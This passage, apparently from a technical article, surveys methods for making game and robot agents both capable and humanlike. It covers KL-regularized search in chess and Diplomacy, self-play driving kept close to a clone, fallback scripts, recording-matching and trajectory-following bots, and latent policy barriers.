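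In chess, a modest amount of this correction made a bot both stronger and more like human players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied the trade-off while the bot looked ahead for its next move, without retraining it. The bot was an early version of Maia that imitated players rated about 1900 and predicted 53.2% of their moves. Looking ahead through 50 simulated continuations raised this to 54.3%. Versions with search could also win over 85% of their games against the version without it.

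Search probably helped because strong players look ahead too. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points for players rated 1900 but only 0.2 for players rated 1100. It also had to stay close to the clone. With the weakest pull towards human play that the researchers tested, accuracy for the stronger players fell to 52.4%, lower than with the clone alone. The researchers did not test these bots against people. Their test positions came from human games, so the result doesn't extend to the positions a bot reaches after its own strange moves. The tests also left out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

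Jacob and colleagues got a similar result in a version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, that allowed no conversation between players. With λ at 0.1, their bot predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it predicted human moves less accurately, but still did so better than search without the penalty and scored about 5% more. Two bots trained by reinforcement learning without such a penalty matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

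Playing like a person helps a bot in Diplomacy, because a player's success depends on what others expect. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, a bot trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly with other kinds of players in the full game. A shooter bot that has to cooperate with human teammates may also benefit from playing like a person. An opponent without teammates has less to gain, because human habits don't necessarily help it win.

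The clearest measurements of the trade-off during practice come from simulated driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a clone on just 30 minutes of human driving, then let a new policy practise in traffic made up of copies of itself. The policy gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty for departing from the clone applied in the states the new policy reached. They then tested the policy among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, and used a separate benchmark to score how closely its driving matched the statistics of human driving.

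| Training | Realism | Caused a collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Practice, staying close to a clone of 30 minutes of driving | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation, using 52 days of driving | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Staying close to the clone made the driving more realistic and cut collisions to a third, although the cars left the road more often. The policy without a clone rushed, finishing in 38 steps on average against 64 for the policy with one. A reward for winning likewise gives a game bot no incentive to slow down. Pure imitation was still the most realistic, and training the clone on more human driving did not close the gap. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect the clone's quality was the limit.

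The car practiced for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, which the simulator completed in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A commercial shooter that runs only in real time could not supply that much practice. The test traffic also could not react to the car, and the results were scored statistically rather than judged by people. In the 200 hardest situations, the rate of collisions the car caused rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

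Practice after cloning doesn't keep a bot's play humanlike if the training no longer uses human play as a reference. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game*, Ackermann, Spang and Gardi (2025) alternated cloning with practice for a reward, gradually shifting from mostly cloning to mostly practice. Their bot won over 70% of its matches against scripted opponents, and training was steadier than with the reward alone. But they had replaced their human recordings with recordings of scripted bots, so nothing in the final bot's training made it resemble a person. They replaced the human recordings because these were heavily biased towards certain actions, but that bias may have been part of what made the play human.

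### Handing over during play

The remaining methods leave the cloned policy unchanged and intervene only when the bot gets into trouble. They first have to detect this, for instance by checking whether the distance between the bot's observation and the closest recorded one exceeds a threshold.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how often false alarms occur. If 1% of observations from normal human play exceed it, a bot that makes 20 decisions a second will set off a false alarm every five seconds on average, even when it plays just like a person. Raising the threshold until only 0.01% exceed it increases the average interval to more than eight minutes, but the bot may then be well into a mistake before the alarm sounds. Requiring several alarms in a row would prevent brief interruptions but add a further delay.

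The simplest response to an unfamiliar state is to hand control to a script. Liu and colleagues did this in Counter-Strike, though their recovery program moved mechanically. Scripts can be written to move more smoothly, and AI models can now write and revise them. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a program for each of 170 game tasks and improve it using recordings of the program's attempts. On average, the programs achieved 47.8% of the possible progress, compared with 30.9% for a trained network that chose the actions itself.

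That comparison somewhat favours the programs, because it compares their best result from up to eight one-minute attempts with a single three-minute run by the network. Still, it suggests that studios could cheaply produce fallback scripts for many situations. Qiu and colleagues measured progress rather than resemblance to human play, so players could still recognise the bot whenever such a script takes over. A developer could ask for human reaction times and uneven turns, but would then be describing human play by hand again, if only for a few seconds at a time.

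### Copying the closest recording

A bot can avoid scripted movement by copying actions from the recordings, as UniTeam's Minecraft bot did in the 2022 contest. It used the VPT network to turn short stretches of play into lists of numbers, compared these to find the recorded moment closest to its current situation, and copied the recording from there for up to 6.4 seconds before searching again. It was the best of the teams' bots at finding caves but fell well behind GoUp's at making waterfalls.

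Such a bot copies every action from a person, so its timing within each recorded stretch should look human. The transitions are less likely to look human, because two consecutive stretches may come from players with different aims or skill. In an unfamiliar state, the search still returns the closest recording, even if it is a poor match. If the recorded player turned 90 degrees to leave a wall and the bot needs to turn 150, copying the turn leaves the bot facing the wall. Searching again doesn't help if nobody recorded a suitable recovery.

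*Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game* (Bignell, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a bot in Bleeding Edge that follows one recorded run while correcting its course. The policy receives the bot's recent frames and a stretch of the recording from slightly further on, and predicts an action that leads from the first to the second. It resembles an inverse dynamics model, except that the future frames come from a person's recording. When the bot gets held up or knocked aside, the program has to choose which part of the recording the bot should aim for next, which is called future alignment.

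The simplest rule moves the bot's target along the recording as time passes, but if the bot gets stuck on a door frame for two seconds, its target may end up in the next room. A second rule finds the recorded position closest to the bot and aims a little further along the recording. This fails when the recorded player stands still. If the player guards a corner for three seconds and the bot looks one second ahead, its target can stay at that corner forever. Routes that cross themselves cause similar problems. A third rule moves the target forward by one frame only when the bot is within a set radius of it, so the target can never go backwards. A fourth adds a smaller radius and lets the target skip ahead when the bot is inside it.

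Bignell and colleagues scored how closely the bot's path matched the recording, with 1 as a perfect match. The rules averaged 0.84, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 over eight routes, in the order above, while a plain clone averaged 0.64. The clone was at a disadvantage because it wasn't told which route to follow, and a humanlike route of its own would have counted as a failure. The researchers preferred the radius rule despite its slightly lower score because of the problems with standing still and loops.

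The best radius had been chosen separately for each test route. With a single radius for all routes, the score was 0.69 or 0.81, depending on the size of the radius. None of the rules worked on a map absent from the main training data. After training on 30 recordings of nearly the same run on that map, most versions could follow the route. A plain clone could too, and it needed no alignment because every player had taken that route.

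A bot that follows a person's recorded run should reproduce some of that person's pace and choice of path. But the recorded player may have stopped for an enemy who isn't there this time, and opponents who meet the same run in every match will soon recognise it. The tests covered movement without combat, and no judges watched them.

### Steering back to familiar states

A bot can aim for whichever familiar state is easiest to reach instead of following one recording. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) does this for robots. The policy learns only from human demonstrations. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict what a sequence of actions will lead to, using both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The attempts need no labels, and failed ones are useful because they show what happens away from the usual path.

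During a task, the program calculates

δ = ‖z − z_near‖²

where z is the network's description of the current view and z_near is the closest description from the demonstrations. While δ is below a threshold, the policy acts alone. Above it, the program uses the dynamics model to predict where the policy's proposed actions will lead, and adjusts them to make the predicted δ smaller. The policy builds its actions from random noise in many small steps, much as NitroGen does, and the program adjusts only the last few of these.

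In a simulated task where two arms pass a hammer between them, this raised success from 68% to 85%. A real robot fitting a belt around two pulleys improved from 55% to 75%, or eight more successes in 40 attempts. Training the policy directly on all of the robot's own attempts lowered success on the hammer task to 60%, so it was important to keep those attempts out of the policy's training. Doing so also helps keep a bot believable, because in familiar states it still plays exactly like the clone, with whatever human habits the clone has learned.

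The correction may look less human. Someone who walks into a wall usually turns towards where they were going, but the bot may turn back the way it came if the closest familiar view is there. The method could also steer a bot away from a clever move that people rarely make, because such a move can be as far from the recordings as a mistake.

Sun and Song say that their method corrects only short deviations close to the demonstrations. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a robot that had to swerve around people and could end up much further from its usual path. The robot completed 91.3% of its tasks, but the researchers had also trained the dynamics model on new recordings in which a person guided the robot back whenever it could not resume by itself.
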